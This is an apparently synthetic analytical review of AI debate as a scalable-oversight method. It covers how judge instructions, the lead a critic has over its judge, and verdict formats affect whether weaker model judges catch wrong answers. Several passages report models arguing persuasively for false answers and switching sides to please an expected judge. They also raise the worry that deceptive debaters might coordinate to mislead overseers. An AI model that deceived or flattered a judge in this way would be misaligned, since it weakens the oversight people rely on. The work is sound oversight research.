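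This shows that a judge could make no logical error and still give the wrong answer, though it does not justify Sonnet's reasoning, which never mentioned such an assumption. A careful reader might work out the convention from the answer options, since a strict closed-world reading would make every statement either true or false and leave no use for "unknown". It is safer to tell the judge the convention than to rely on the judge to infer it.

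The mermaid puzzle does not have this ambiguity. In it, a dove with one friend is in Ankara, a mermaid called Pablo has a notebook measuring 19 by 12 inches, and there is a snake called Beauty. The question is whether the mermaid reveals a secret to the llama.

The dove is in Turkey, so under Rule 6 it takes over the mouse's emperor. Rule 2 would prevent this if the dove had more than nine friends, but it has one, so the stated priority of Rule 6 over Rule 2 does not apply. Under Rule 1, the mermaid does not reveal the secret once any animal has taken over the emperor.

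Rule 4 leads to the opposite conclusion and has priority over Rule 1. It applies to an animal that does not build a power plant near the chihuahua's fields and negotiates a deal with the woodpecker. The mermaid meets the first condition because her notebook fits in the box that Rule 3 specifies. The post's diagram also shows Rule 5 as support for this, although Rule 5 requires her name and the snake's to begin with the same letter. No printed fact or rule establishes the second condition, that the mermaid negotiates with the woodpecker.

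Rule 4 therefore does not apply, Rule 1 stands, and the answer should be "disproved", but the post's answer is "proved". The negotiation appears in the diagram's box for Rule 4, but no arrow leads to it from any fact. Unlike in the liger puzzle, the closed-world assumption makes no difference, because it would make the negotiation false. The post's answer could still be right if the author left out a fact when copying the puzzle.

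### A short instruction

An instruction that covers these cases could read as follows.

1. Work from the facts towards the question. A rule applies only if each of its conditions is a stated fact, common knowledge, or the settled conclusion of another rule that applies.
2. If you cannot establish something in this way, treat it as unproved, not as false. A condition that something does *not* happen needs support like any other.
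3. Use a priority only when two rules both apply and their conclusions contradict each other. The higher-ranked rule then wins outright. Otherwise, ignore the priority.
4. Give no extra force to words such as "never", "definitely" or "for sure".
5. Answer "proved" if you can derive the statement and "disproved" if you can derive its opposite. Answer "unknown" only if you can derive neither, and not because the argument is long or you feel unsure.

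The first step allows common knowledge because many of the puzzles depend on it. The mermaid puzzle, for example, requires knowing where Ankara is. The second step follows the convention of these puzzles, and a designer working from a timetable would reverse it.

The fourth step depends on how Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues built the dataset. Their program turns each logical rule into English with one of several templates. One template may produce "does not" and another "definitely does not", with no difference in meaning. In a real rulebook the wording might matter. If the drafter used "never" to rule out exceptions, the designer would have to record that as a priority instead of leaving the judge to guess it from the tone.

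Real rulebooks also contain conflicts that nobody has ranked. The dataset has none, because its program produces only puzzles whose priorities can settle every conflict. For other rulebooks, the judge's instruction needs another line, for example "If two applicable rules contradict each other and no priority covers them, neither conclusion follows."

Debaters can take over much of the second step. A judge working alone has to search the whole puzzle before deciding that nothing establishes a condition, but a judge in a debate can ask the side relying on a rule to show that each condition holds. In the liger debate, the debater arguing for "disproved" would have had to support the claim about the songbird, and no support existed. As in the original theory of debate, the burden would fall on a debater who can be refuted by a single missing step. This approach relies on debaters who can find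 the support when it exists, which PaLM 62B failed to do for the dachshund. It also assumes that the judge can see the rules, because a judge who sees only quotations may confuse a condition that nobody quoted with one that nothing establishes.

### What better instructions have achieved so far

Nobody appears to have tested an instruction like this in a debate, with either moderate-tier or high-tier judges. The nearest evidence comes from models solving the puzzles alone. For *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues added clarifications to the puzzle prompt. Under these, the answer is "unknown" when a statement "can neither be proved nor disproved", a rule applies only if all its conditions can be proved, and a preference breaks the tie when two applicable rules lead to contradictory conclusions. The clarifications cover most of the instruction above, including the point that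 decides the liger puzzle.

The models gave the excess "unknown" answers described earlier despite these clarifications. The last column shows how far each model's share of "unknown" answers exceeds the correct 33.3%. At least that share of the model's answers were wrongly "unknown".

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Answered "unknown" (%) | Wrongly "unknown", at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 29.5 | 67.4 | 34.1 |
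| Gemma 2 27B | 39.5 | 77.6 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 41.0 | 82.4 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.5 | 73.3 | 40.0 |
| o3-mini (high) | 53.0 | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.5 | 39.7 | 6.4 |

GPT-4o was wrong on 59% of the puzzles, and a mistaken "unknown" accounts for at least 49 of those 59 percentage points. These figures are slightly approximate because the shares leave out responses with no answer. Every model received the clarifications, so the results can't show whether they helped, only that a model can still answer "unknown" when it fails to find a proof, even if the prompt defines the term.

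All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but they are still useful for comparing the models with each other. Across all 23 tasks in the benchmark, o3-mini answered 54.2% of questions correctly and DeepSeek R1 34.9%. On these puzzles, DeepSeek R1 scored higher and o3-mini answered "unknown" far more often, so a designer who chose between them by overall score would have picked the model more likely to answer "unknown".

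If a model answers "unknown" because it cannot find a proof, a debate might help more than an instruction, since a debater can supply the proof and the judge then only has to check it. An instruction should matter more for a judge that has the proof but misuses a priority, as Sonnet did. A test that gave a judge both remedies at once would not show which had worked.

Newer benchmarks could make such tests easier. *ArgGYM* (2026) generates defeasible-reasoning problems with a program and verifies them with a reasoning engine. *DERELAB* (2026) has a separate type of question for conflicts between sources of different priority, and keeps the characters in those questions apart from the rest so that a wrong answer reflects how the model handled priority. It also includes a form of conflict that *BoardgameQA* lacks, in which a low-priority source claims that a rule connecting two steps is blocked,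 and a high-priority source adds a new rule that bypasses the blocked step without disputing the claim. A judge looking only for two rules with opposite conclusions would miss this conflict. It would have to follow the new route and see that it restores the conclusion.

### The same debates under two judge prompts

Elasky and colleagues tested how much the judge's instructions matter in real debates, though on programming problems, not rule conflicts. Their original prompt had four clauses meant to make the judge careful. The judge had to work through an example before giving a verdict, treat the proposer's defence of its own answer as biased, name a specific failing input before rejecting an answer, and lean towards accepting when in doubt.

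The researchers then looked at debates where both debaters had correctly agreed that the program worked, but the judge had gone from right after the opening statements to wrong after the full exchange. The judge tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and overrule both debaters. The researchers removed all four clauses and had the judge evaluate the same transcripts again, and did the same with a larger judge. The table gives macro-F1 scores, with the gains calculated before rounding.

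| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

With the smaller judge, the simpler prompt cut the gain from debate almost in half, from 14.0 points to 7.3. The judge did no worse with debate, but it became better at assessing an answer without a critic, so the critic had less to add. The clauses in the original prompt had lowered the baseline, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. The change had little effect on the larger judge, whose gain of 1.9 points under the simpler prompt was not statistically significant.

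Simpler instructions do not help every weaker judge. A third judge, gpt-oss-20B, is smaller than either Qwen model, yet its score on debates fell from 0.787 to 0.732 under the simpler prompt. Part of the fall came from formatting. The share of its debate verdicts that a program could read dropped from over 99% to 87%, apparently because the model had been using the removed clauses as a guide to layout. Debate produced no significant gain with this judge under either prompt. The effect of an instruction seems to depend on model family as well as size, so designers have to test it on the judge they plan to use.

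A test of an instruction about priorities should also give the judge that instruction in the baseline condition. Otherwise, the comparison will mix the effect of the instruction with the effect of the debate. Asking a weak judge to check every condition may also lead it to invent missing ones, much as the smaller Qwen judge invented counterexamples. The risk should be lower when the judge goes through a fixed list of conditions than when it has to think up a failing case itself, but that is a guess.

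A good test would also report accuracy separately for the two types of conflict. The program that generates *BoardgameQA* has a setting for the proportion of each, so such puzzles are easy to produce. If the instruction works as intended, accuracy should rise on puzzles where the higher-ranked rule fails to apply and stay the same on puzzles where it does apply. If accuracy rose on the first type but fell on the second, the judge would just be relying less on priorities overall. Running the test with several judges from each tier would show whether stronger models need this help more, as *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* suggests they might.

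### Priorities that are matters of degree

The author extends the lesson about priorities to law, medicine and military planning, but calls these implications speculative. The lesson applies only partly to law, where some priorities are true rankings. A constitution outranks an ordinary statute, and a specific exception usually outranks the general rule it qualifies. A judge model that let an exception win without checking whether it applied to the case would make the liger mistake, which the instruction would address.

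Other legal questions require balancing. Suppose a newspaper publishes a minister's medical records. The minister's right to privacy and the freedom of the press both apply, but they lead to opposite results, and no ranking set in advance decides between them. A court may ask how serious the intrusion was and how much the public needed to know. A model following the instruction would have no priority to apply at the third step. It would have to make one up or answer "unknown", neither of which a court can do.

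Balancing also lets several minor considerations together outweigh a major one, which the puzzles never allow. In the liger puzzle, Rules 2 and 4 both lead to the pelican swearing to the liger, and Rule 5 outranks each of them. If some animal did suspect the dalmatian, Rule 5 would win even if the pelican had a sharp object as well as a time machine.

The same difficulty can arise with ordinary evidence. Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues suggest that priorities between sources might reflect how recent or credible they are. Recency often works as a strict ranking. For example, a new timetable replaces the old one. Credibility usually does not, because two fairly reliable witnesses who agree may deserve more belief than one slightly better witness who contradicts them. A judge told to side with the highest-ranked source would ignore that agreement. Here the debaters should argue about how much weight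 each source or principle deserves, and the judge should be told to compare those arguments instead of looking for a rule that overrides the others.

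## How far the critic must be ahead of the judge

Clear instructions can't help a judge much unless the debaters notice something the judge would have missed, so the debaters need some advantage over it. Researchers have measured that advantage in several ways, not all of which predict when debate helps. The most direct evidence, from the proposer–critic debates of Elasky and colleagues, suggests that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a different skill from solving the problems.

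### Stronger debaters and hidden facts

In early work, Khan and colleagues varied the strength of the debaters. To make a debater more persuasive, they had one model write several versions of each argument and a second model pick the most convincing one. They rated 20 debaters in a tournament using Elo, the measure of playing strength used in chess. When debaters argued against copies of themselves, those with higher ratings led the judge to the right verdict more often.

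Persuasive skill helped debaters more when they were defending the true answer. With consultants, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive, because optimisation mostly improved the case for wrong answers and there was no opponent to expose them. Model judges were right 54% of the time with a consultant and 76% with a debate, while human judges were right 78% and 88% of the time.

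The debaters in this experiment were stronger only because they had read the story, which Khan and colleagues list as a limitation. Kenton and colleagues also tested other kinds of advantage. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate on nine tasks before four judges. In some tasks only the debaters had an article to read, while in others the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy throughout. When the judge couldn't see the article, debate also beat the judge's unaided answers, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. On text tasks where nothing was hidden, the results against unaided answers were mixed.

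| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. The two judges in between are the better test of oversight, and debate helped them little or not at all.

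Stronger debaters also mattered less here than they had for Khan and colleagues. Judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters when the debate was about an article they couldn't see, probably because they depended on the debaters for facts. In other debates, the debaters' ratings made hardly any difference. The evidence that stronger debaters help is therefore strong for debates about hidden texts but weak elsewhere.

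### Five pairings of debater and judge

Elasky and colleagues removed the hidden text. Their judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and only had to say whether the answer was correct. The proposer and critic were copies of the same model, which was stronger than the judge, and they argued over two rounds. Both could win if the answer was right and the critic agreed with it.

The code problems were 976 tasks from *CodeContests+*, a set of competitive-programming problems with improved tests. The logic problems were the 120 puzzles of *ARC-AGI-2*, in which a solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A program could check every answer by running the code on hidden tests or comparing the grid with the correct one cell by cell.

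The table shows the share of problems each model solved alone and the gain in macro-F1 from replacing consultancy with debate. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves (%) | Judge solves (%) | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
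| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in two. The first gain fell to 7.3 points under a simpler judge prompt. The experiment could have missed a real gain of about three points with gpt-oss, or five with the smaller Qwen pairing.

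The gap in solving ability doesn't explain the split. The larger Qwen pairing had the smallest gap of the five, at 8.5 points, and gained 14 points from debate. The smaller Qwen pairing had a gap of 13.2 points and gained nothing.

Extra text and computing time don't explain it either. In a preliminary test on code, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two consultants, each defending its own answer. The larger Qwen pairing's judge did not improve significantly, and the smaller pairing's judge did 5.6 points worse.

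### The critic's lead over the judge

A better predictor compares how well the critic and the judge decide whether to agree with an answer, when the judge sees only the problem and the answer. Elasky and colleagues call the difference between the critic's and judge's macro-F1 scores the critic–judge classifier gap.

The next table compares this lead with the gain from the critic's first message over a judge who sees only the answer. That message accounts for almost all of the benefit of a full debate. The scores and leads are approximate because they are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong verdicts.

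| Debater and judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, answer alone | Critic's lead (points) | Gain from first message (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 19 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.74 | 16 | 17.7 |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 12 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | −6 | −1.6 |

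The gains closely track the critics' leads over their judges, and the last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero. The gpt-oss critic was a worse classifier than its judge. Elasky and colleagues call the gap slight and within noise, but six points on nearly a thousand problems looks like more than noise.

The rerun with Qwen3.5-122B as judge is a more controlled test because the answers and critiques stayed the same. The larger judge scored 0.80 from the answer alone, compared with 0.66 for the original judge, which cut the critic's lead from about 19 points to about 5. The gain from the critic's first message fell from 18.5 points to 4.6 because the larger judge was already more accurate without it.

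This also shows that a judge can benefit slightly from a critic built on the same model. The critic may catch errors that the judge happens to miss. In principle, an equally good critic could help a good deal if the two rarely made the same mistakes, so the critic probably doesn't strictly need to be ahead of the judge.

### Why checking better than solving is not enough

All five debater models were better at verifying answers than at producing them, but critiques from two of them gave their judges no measurable help. Supporters of debate often argue that it should work because of this difference, which researchers call the generator–verifier gap.

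A positive generator–verifier gap means only that the critic does better than it would by agreeing with every answer. Each critic assessed answers written by a copy of itself, so one that always agreed would be right exactly as often as the model solves problems.

In the gpt-oss pairing, the larger model solved 67.7% of the problems and was right about 80% of the time as a critic, a gap of 12 points. The smaller model solved only 59% of the problems but was right about 83% of the time when it judged the larger model's answers alone. So it was also better at checking than at solving, and it checked more accurately than the critic.

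The size of the debater's generator–verifier gap is a better predictor of gains than whether a gap exists. The gap was about 16 points or more in the three pairings that gained and about 12 or less in the two that didn't, so in hindsight a cut-off of 14 would have sorted all five correctly. However, the gap can't explain why the benefit of the critic's first message fell by three quarters when the judge changed, because the gap stayed the same.

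### Checking the critic or repeating it

The second condition concerns how the judge uses a critique. Elasky and colleagues distinguish between treating it as a claim to verify and as testimony to summarise.

One code problem gives *n* and *s* and asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program ruled out totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. This occurs when all the other nodes hang directly from the root, so that the root's subtree has *n* nodes and each of the others has one.

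Without a critic, the judge traced the program on the sample inputs and one trivial case, marked them all as passing, and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out the correct minimum total. The judge worked through the reasoning itself and tried three nodes with a total of three. The program should have rejected that input, because the smallest possible total for three nodes is five, so the judge ruled against the program.

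A gpt-oss debate went differently. The program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer was 1. The critic named this input but misstated what the program would print. The judge could have settled the matter by working through three lines of code. Instead, it wrongly stated in a table that the code had a special case for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The researchers measured how common each behaviour was by having a Claude Opus model answer a fixed set of questions about verdicts. The table shows how often judges did some of their own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

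| Judge | Answer alone (%) | Consultancy (%) | Answer and critic's first message (%) | Full debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78 | 88 | 100 | 91 |
| Opus 4.5 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67 | 82 | 16 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 | 67 | 25 | 53 |

The three judges that gained from debate checked their correct verdicts 78 to 100% of the time. The other two checked theirs 61 to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 53% of the time with one. They were able to check answers but often didn't when the critic offered an opinion.

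No person has verified the reviewer's labels behind these rates, and on the code problems each figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 13 points. The reviewer also belongs to the same model family as Opus 4.5, which scored highest. The contrast is more reliable than the exact rates, because a reviewer that was too generous to everyone could not easily produce a fall from 67% to 16% in the same judge.

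The accuracy scores can't confirm that checking caused the gains, because the three successful judges could have copied the critic's verdicts. A judge that did so would gain exactly the critic's lead, and the three judges' gains were within about two points of that lead.

One logic puzzle shows that at least some judges did more than follow the critic. A consultant claimed that the answer grid contained the original input in two corners and flipped copies in the other two. The judge, Opus 4.5, compared rows that the consultant had already checked and accepted the claim, even though one of the example grids contradicted it. In the debate, the critic objected that the input appeared twice, but later dropped the objection. Opus 4.5 pursued it anyway, checked it against all five examples, and correctly rejected the answer.

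Checking also protects the judge when the critic is wrong. The critics mostly erred by agreeing with wrong answers, but on code they objected to a correct answer in 3.0 to 10.7% of debates, compared with 0.8 to 1.7% on the logic puzzles. In one case the critic traced a correct program but left out a step that updated a counter. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the same trace.

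### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Most of the improvement over consultancy came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues report that false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, measures how much error remained.

| Judge | False positives, share of all verdicts: consultancy → debate (%) | Approximate false positive rate: consultancy → debate (%) |
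|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 16.0 → 8.7 | 61 → 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.3 → 8.3 | 49 → 22 |
| Opus 4.5 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 70 → 47 |

Debate cut the judges' false positive rate by roughly a third to a half without making them reject more correct answers. That is a substantial improvement for anyone using the verdicts as rewards. But even with a critic far enough ahead of it to help, Opus 4.5 accepted almost half of the wrong answers it saw, largely because the critic had agreed with them.

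A critic can help a judge accept more correct answers or reject more wrong ones, depending on which mistake the judge tends to make. Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct grids when it saw only the answer. The critic's first message raised its acceptance rate by 33.3 percentage points for correct answers, but also by 8.5 points for wrong ones. In the larger Qwen pairing, the same kind of message lowered the judge's acceptance rate by 35 points for wrong answers and barely changed it for correct ones.

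### What the five pairings leave unsettled

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate requires both a critic with a useful lead over the judge and a judge that keeps checking when a critic appears. The main weakness of the evidence is that it doesn't show what happens when only one of these conditions holds. Among the five pairings, both judges that failed to gain had a critic with no useful lead, and both also stopped checking when a critic appeared.

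A judge may not need to check critiques to score better. Suppose gpt-oss-20B judged critiques from Qwen3.5-122B instead of from the larger model in its own family. If the critic were clearly more capable, the judge could become more accurate just by repeating what it read. Developers would then be relying on the stronger model's honesty, which is what oversight is supposed to test. Planting false objections among the critiques would expose this copying, because a judge that checked them would reject at least some.

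The effects of model and task also can't be separated, because no model was used in both tasks. Both logic pairings used models from leading commercial developers and gained from debate, while all three code pairings used open-weight models and only one gained. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so a more general difference in ability could account for both conditions.

The results come only from problems with answers that a program can verify, and it is unclear how well they carry over to other work, such as the research proposals and long plans that Elasky and colleagues most want to supervise. Mathematics problems marked only on the final answer also caused trouble, because the models sometimes reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. A critic could then find a real flaw in the reasoning and use it to give the judge a good argument for the wrong verdict.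 The team expects marking schemes that give credit for each step to suit debate better, but has not yet tested this.

The first condition also does not transfer neatly to debates with assigned positions. A critic that is free to agree or disagree shows how well it can classify answers, but a debater arguing for an assigned answer does not. Carro and colleagues chose not to report their debaters' accuracy on the task for a related reason. Knowing the right answer does not guarantee that a debater can argue persuasively for a false statement when assigned one.

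### A judge that is too far behind

If a bigger lead gives the critic more to offer, it might seem best to use the strongest critic available. But a judge may be unable to follow the dispute. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested much weaker judges on expert-level questions and found that they were right only 49.2% of the time after a standard debate. Their theory considers cases where two models start with different answers and one is right. Leaving out small error terms, the judge's accuracy is approximately

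*P*(both settle on the truth) + *P*(they still disagree) × *q*,

where *q* is the probability that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. It falls towards one half as the judge's ability falls towards zero. In standard debate neither side can concede, so the models always disagree at the end and accuracy is just *q*. However good the arguments are, a judge who can't assess them is guessing.

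Jiang and colleagues instead let the models change their minds and look together for the point their disagreement depends on. This raised the judges' accuracy to 62.1%. If the models reach agreement, the judge's ability matters much less, but the models' reliability matters more, because the judge will usually accept a wrong answer that both settle on. The researchers assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledge that a dishonest model would threaten either format.

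### What this means for capability tiers

Elasky and colleagues propose a capability threshold for judges. It fits the three original code judges, since only the one that solved the most problems gained. But solving ability doesn't work as a general threshold, because Gemini 3 Flash solved just one logic puzzle in eight and still became a much better judge with a critic's help. It could check a claim about a grid even when it couldn't have found the rule itself.

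The benefit also has an upper limit. A more capable judge is more likely to check what it reads but has less to gain from a given critic, as was the case with the larger Qwen judge. A designer who wants accurate verdicts should still prefer the more capable judge, even though it makes the debate look less useful.

The critic's lead over the judge depends on both models and the task, so it can't be read from a tier, which describes only one model. Qwen3.5-35B gained 14 points as a judge of Qwen3.5-122B, but as the critic for Qwen3-4B it gave the judge no measurable help, even though its tier was the same in both cases. To predict whether a debate will help, a designer needs to know how well the critic and judge each recognise wrong answers on the task, and whether that judge keeps checking after the critic has spoken.

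## Which positions are argued and which verdicts are allowed

A critic that can spot a wrong answer is useful only if the protocol lets it object and allows the judge to give the correct verdict. The designer can assign the debaters opposite answers, let one debater choose an answer and make the other oppose it, have two models each propose an answer, or let a critic agree with the proposer. These choices matter most when no debater argues for the right answer.

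### Defending an assigned answer

If one of two assigned answers is correct, the judge always hears a case for it, but the other debater has to argue for something false. In their 2024 tests, Kenton and colleagues rated each debater separately for when it had the correct answer and when it had the wrong one. All the debaters were more persuasive with the correct answer, as the theory of debate predicts. However, developers had trained these models to be honest, which may have made them worse at arguing for wrong answers.

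A model may also believe the false answer it has to defend, and then it isn't lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied belief separately from truth by using 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They first asked four models each question in several wordings and dropped questions where any model's answer changed. The models then argued both sides with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, and all four were more persuasive when defending their own view.

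Yet when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments, it rated those against a model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. Haiku may also have already agreed with the debaters. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, it picked the same side of a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. If all five models tend to share opinions, a debater would win more often with its own view even if it argued both sides equally well.

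The choice of false answer matters too. In *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning*, the correct answer determined what the opponent argued.

| Correct answer | Opponent's answer | Largest change the author highlights (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Disproved | Gemini 1.5 Flash, −32.5 |
| Disproved | Unknown | Claude 3.5 Haiku, +47.5 |
| Unknown | Proved | DeepSeek V3, +28.6 |

These changes are measured against the study's flawed baseline, so they don't show the effect of debate. The table also shows a design flaw. Each pair of positions occurs with only one correct answer, so a judge trained on these debates could learn that "disproved" is right whenever the other option is "unknown", and score 100% without reading an argument. The judges in the study had no chance to learn this. Pairing each correct answer equally often with each of the two wrong ones would remove the clue.

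### Letting a debater choose

Kenton and colleagues reused debates they had already run with assigned answers as their open debates. They counted a debater as having chosen its side if its assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images.

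In open consultancy, judges tended to accept the consultant's choice, so their accuracy depended on whether it was correct. With an opponent present, judges were somewhat less accurate when the first debater had chosen correctly, but much better at noticing when it had chosen wrongly.

Debate didn't always improve overall accuracy, because a judge can do well by believing a model that is usually right. On questions with hidden articles, open consultancy gave more accurate verdicts than open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did worse with debate. A designer may still prefer debate for training, since rewarding a model's mistakes would reinforce them.

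Kenton and colleagues also found that judges were worse at catching a consultant's own mistakes than wrong answers the researchers had assigned to it. They suspect this is because a model's own mistakes are concentrated on harder questions, while assigned wrong answers are spread evenly. Tests with assigned answers may therefore make a judge look better at catching real errors than it is.

A model that is allowed to choose its side may not argue for what it believes. Carro and colleagues described a judge with the opposite outlook to each model, then asked the model to pick a side. For example, a model that put duty above retribution was told about a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to prefer, but rarely switched without a description of the judge. A designer who wants to know what a debater believes should record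 its answer before telling it anything about the judge.

### Two proposers who are both wrong

When two debaters propose solutions independently, neither has to defend an answer it would not have given. The judge sees both solutions and the debate about them. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported tests of this format in which the judge could accept both solutions, one, or neither. They paired GPT-5-mini debaters with a GPT-5-nano judge, and Qwen3-8B debaters with a Qwen3-4B judge.

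The worst result came from the GPT-5 models on BigCodeBench+ (BCB+), a corrected set of programming tasks. The judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments and 39% under dual consultancy, where each proposer defended its own solution without answering the other. Under debate it accepted 90%. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdict was correct 62% of the time under consultancy and 11% under debate.

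Elasky and Nakasako compared a judge's verdicts on the same questions with and without the arguments. Consultancy changed 4.6% of verdicts. Debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes made the judge less accurate, so debate turned about 16% of all verdicts from right to wrong and improved at most 5%. They think this happens because the judge sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right.

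Their preliminary analysis also suggests that judges were biased towards calling both solutions correct. This is a different mistake from assuming that one side must be right. Reminding the judge that both can be wrong might correct that assumption, but a judge that accepts nearly every solution may instead need to get better at checking them.

On these tasks, both solutions were correct in 82% of rounds, so accepting everything also worked most of the time. The 90% figure comes from at most the remaining 18% of rounds.

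Model judges can be too agreeable even when they aren't judging a debate. For AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, researchers at the National University of Singapore had 14 models assess feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The models recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

With two proposers, debate gave significantly less accurate verdicts than consultancy in six of eight comparisons across both model families and both tasks, and made no detectable difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues later abandoned the format because it gave debaters no incentive to engage with each other. The judge assessed each debater only on its own answer, so a debater with a wrong solution gained nothing by exposing another wrong solution. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this format than against debates in which one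 side wins by refuting the other.

### Why the judges scored 0%

*AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* also reports debates where neither side defended the correct answer. Every judge scored 0%. The author calls this a catastrophic failure and warns that deceptive systems might coordinate on persuasive but wrong arguments.

The result almost certainly follows from the choice of verdicts. The post doesn't include the judge's instructions, but both printed verdicts end by naming option A or option B, and the judge in the companion *AI Debate Simulator* also picks a winner. If the debaters argue for "proved" and "disproved" when the truth is "unknown", a judge that can only pick a winner would score 0% even if both arguments were terrible and it believed neither.

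The uniform score supports this reading. If a judge could give the third answer and did so in just 5% of debates, the probability of never seeing it in 120 debates would be 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2%. The judges are unlikely to have all avoided it by chance, especially since the same models, working alone, solved 46 to 69% of the puzzles.

The result is therefore not evidence about persuasion or about how capable a judge needs to be. Elasky and Nakasako's 11% is better evidence of danger, because their judge could reject both solutions and usually didn't. A fair rerun of the puzzle debates would let the judge choose among all three answers and record how often it picked the one nobody defended.

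### Giving the judge more than two verdicts

The simplest remedy is to let the judge answer "neither". Elasky and Nakasako tested a version of this with small judges, and the judges still accepted wrong solutions. Whether the option improves accuracy depends on how often both debaters are wrong and how often the judge misuses it.

Let *w* be the share of debates in which both sides are wrong, and *c* the share of those in which the judge says "neither". Let *m* be the share of the other debates in which the judge abandons a correct answer for "neither". Compared with a forced choice between the two sides, the extra verdict raises accuracy if

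*w* × *c* > (1 − *w*) × *m*.

Suppose both sides are wrong in 10% of debates. If the judge catches 11% of those cases, as GPT-5-nano did under debate, the option helps only if *m* is below about 1.2%. If it catches 62%, as it did under consultancy, *m* can be as high as 6.9%. An agreeable judge will gain little from the option because it will seldom use it, while a judge that hedges may use it too often. GPT-4o, for instance, gave far too many "unknown" answers on puzzles even without a debate.

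On the board-game puzzles, the meaning of "neither" would also depend on which answers the debaters argue for. It would mean "unknown" if they argue for "proved" and "disproved", but "disproved" if they argue for "proved" and "unknown". Asking the judge to name one of the three answers avoids this confusion.

Another remedy is to have one debater for each possible answer, which guarantees that one of them defends the truth. The puzzle study proposes this but did not test it. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes a similar format for reading-comprehension questions, with one model arguing for each answer the judge could choose, but its experiment reduced the four answers to two. Its author guessed that keeping all four would make the judge less accurate overall but might increase debate's advantage over some of the baselines.

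If each possible answer had its own debater, the judge would have more arguments to compare and a lower chance of guessing correctly, 33% with three answers and 25% with four. This probably suits a judge that can check each argument, but it may give a weak judge more ways to go wrong. In the puzzles, a judge with a habit of answering "unknown" would hear an argument for that answer every time, although it would also hear a proof if another debater could find one. The format only works when someone can list the answers in advance. A programming task has too many possible solutions to give each one a debater.

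Graded confidence, such as a percentage, lets a judge express doubt without choosing "unknown". The puzzle study suggests it for more capable models, whose uncertainty may not fit a few fixed categories, but does not test it. Percentages don't help if they must add up to 100 across two wrong answers, because one wrong answer then gets at least 50%. The judge should either spread its confidence over every possible answer or rate each proposed answer separately, so that both proposed answers can score low.

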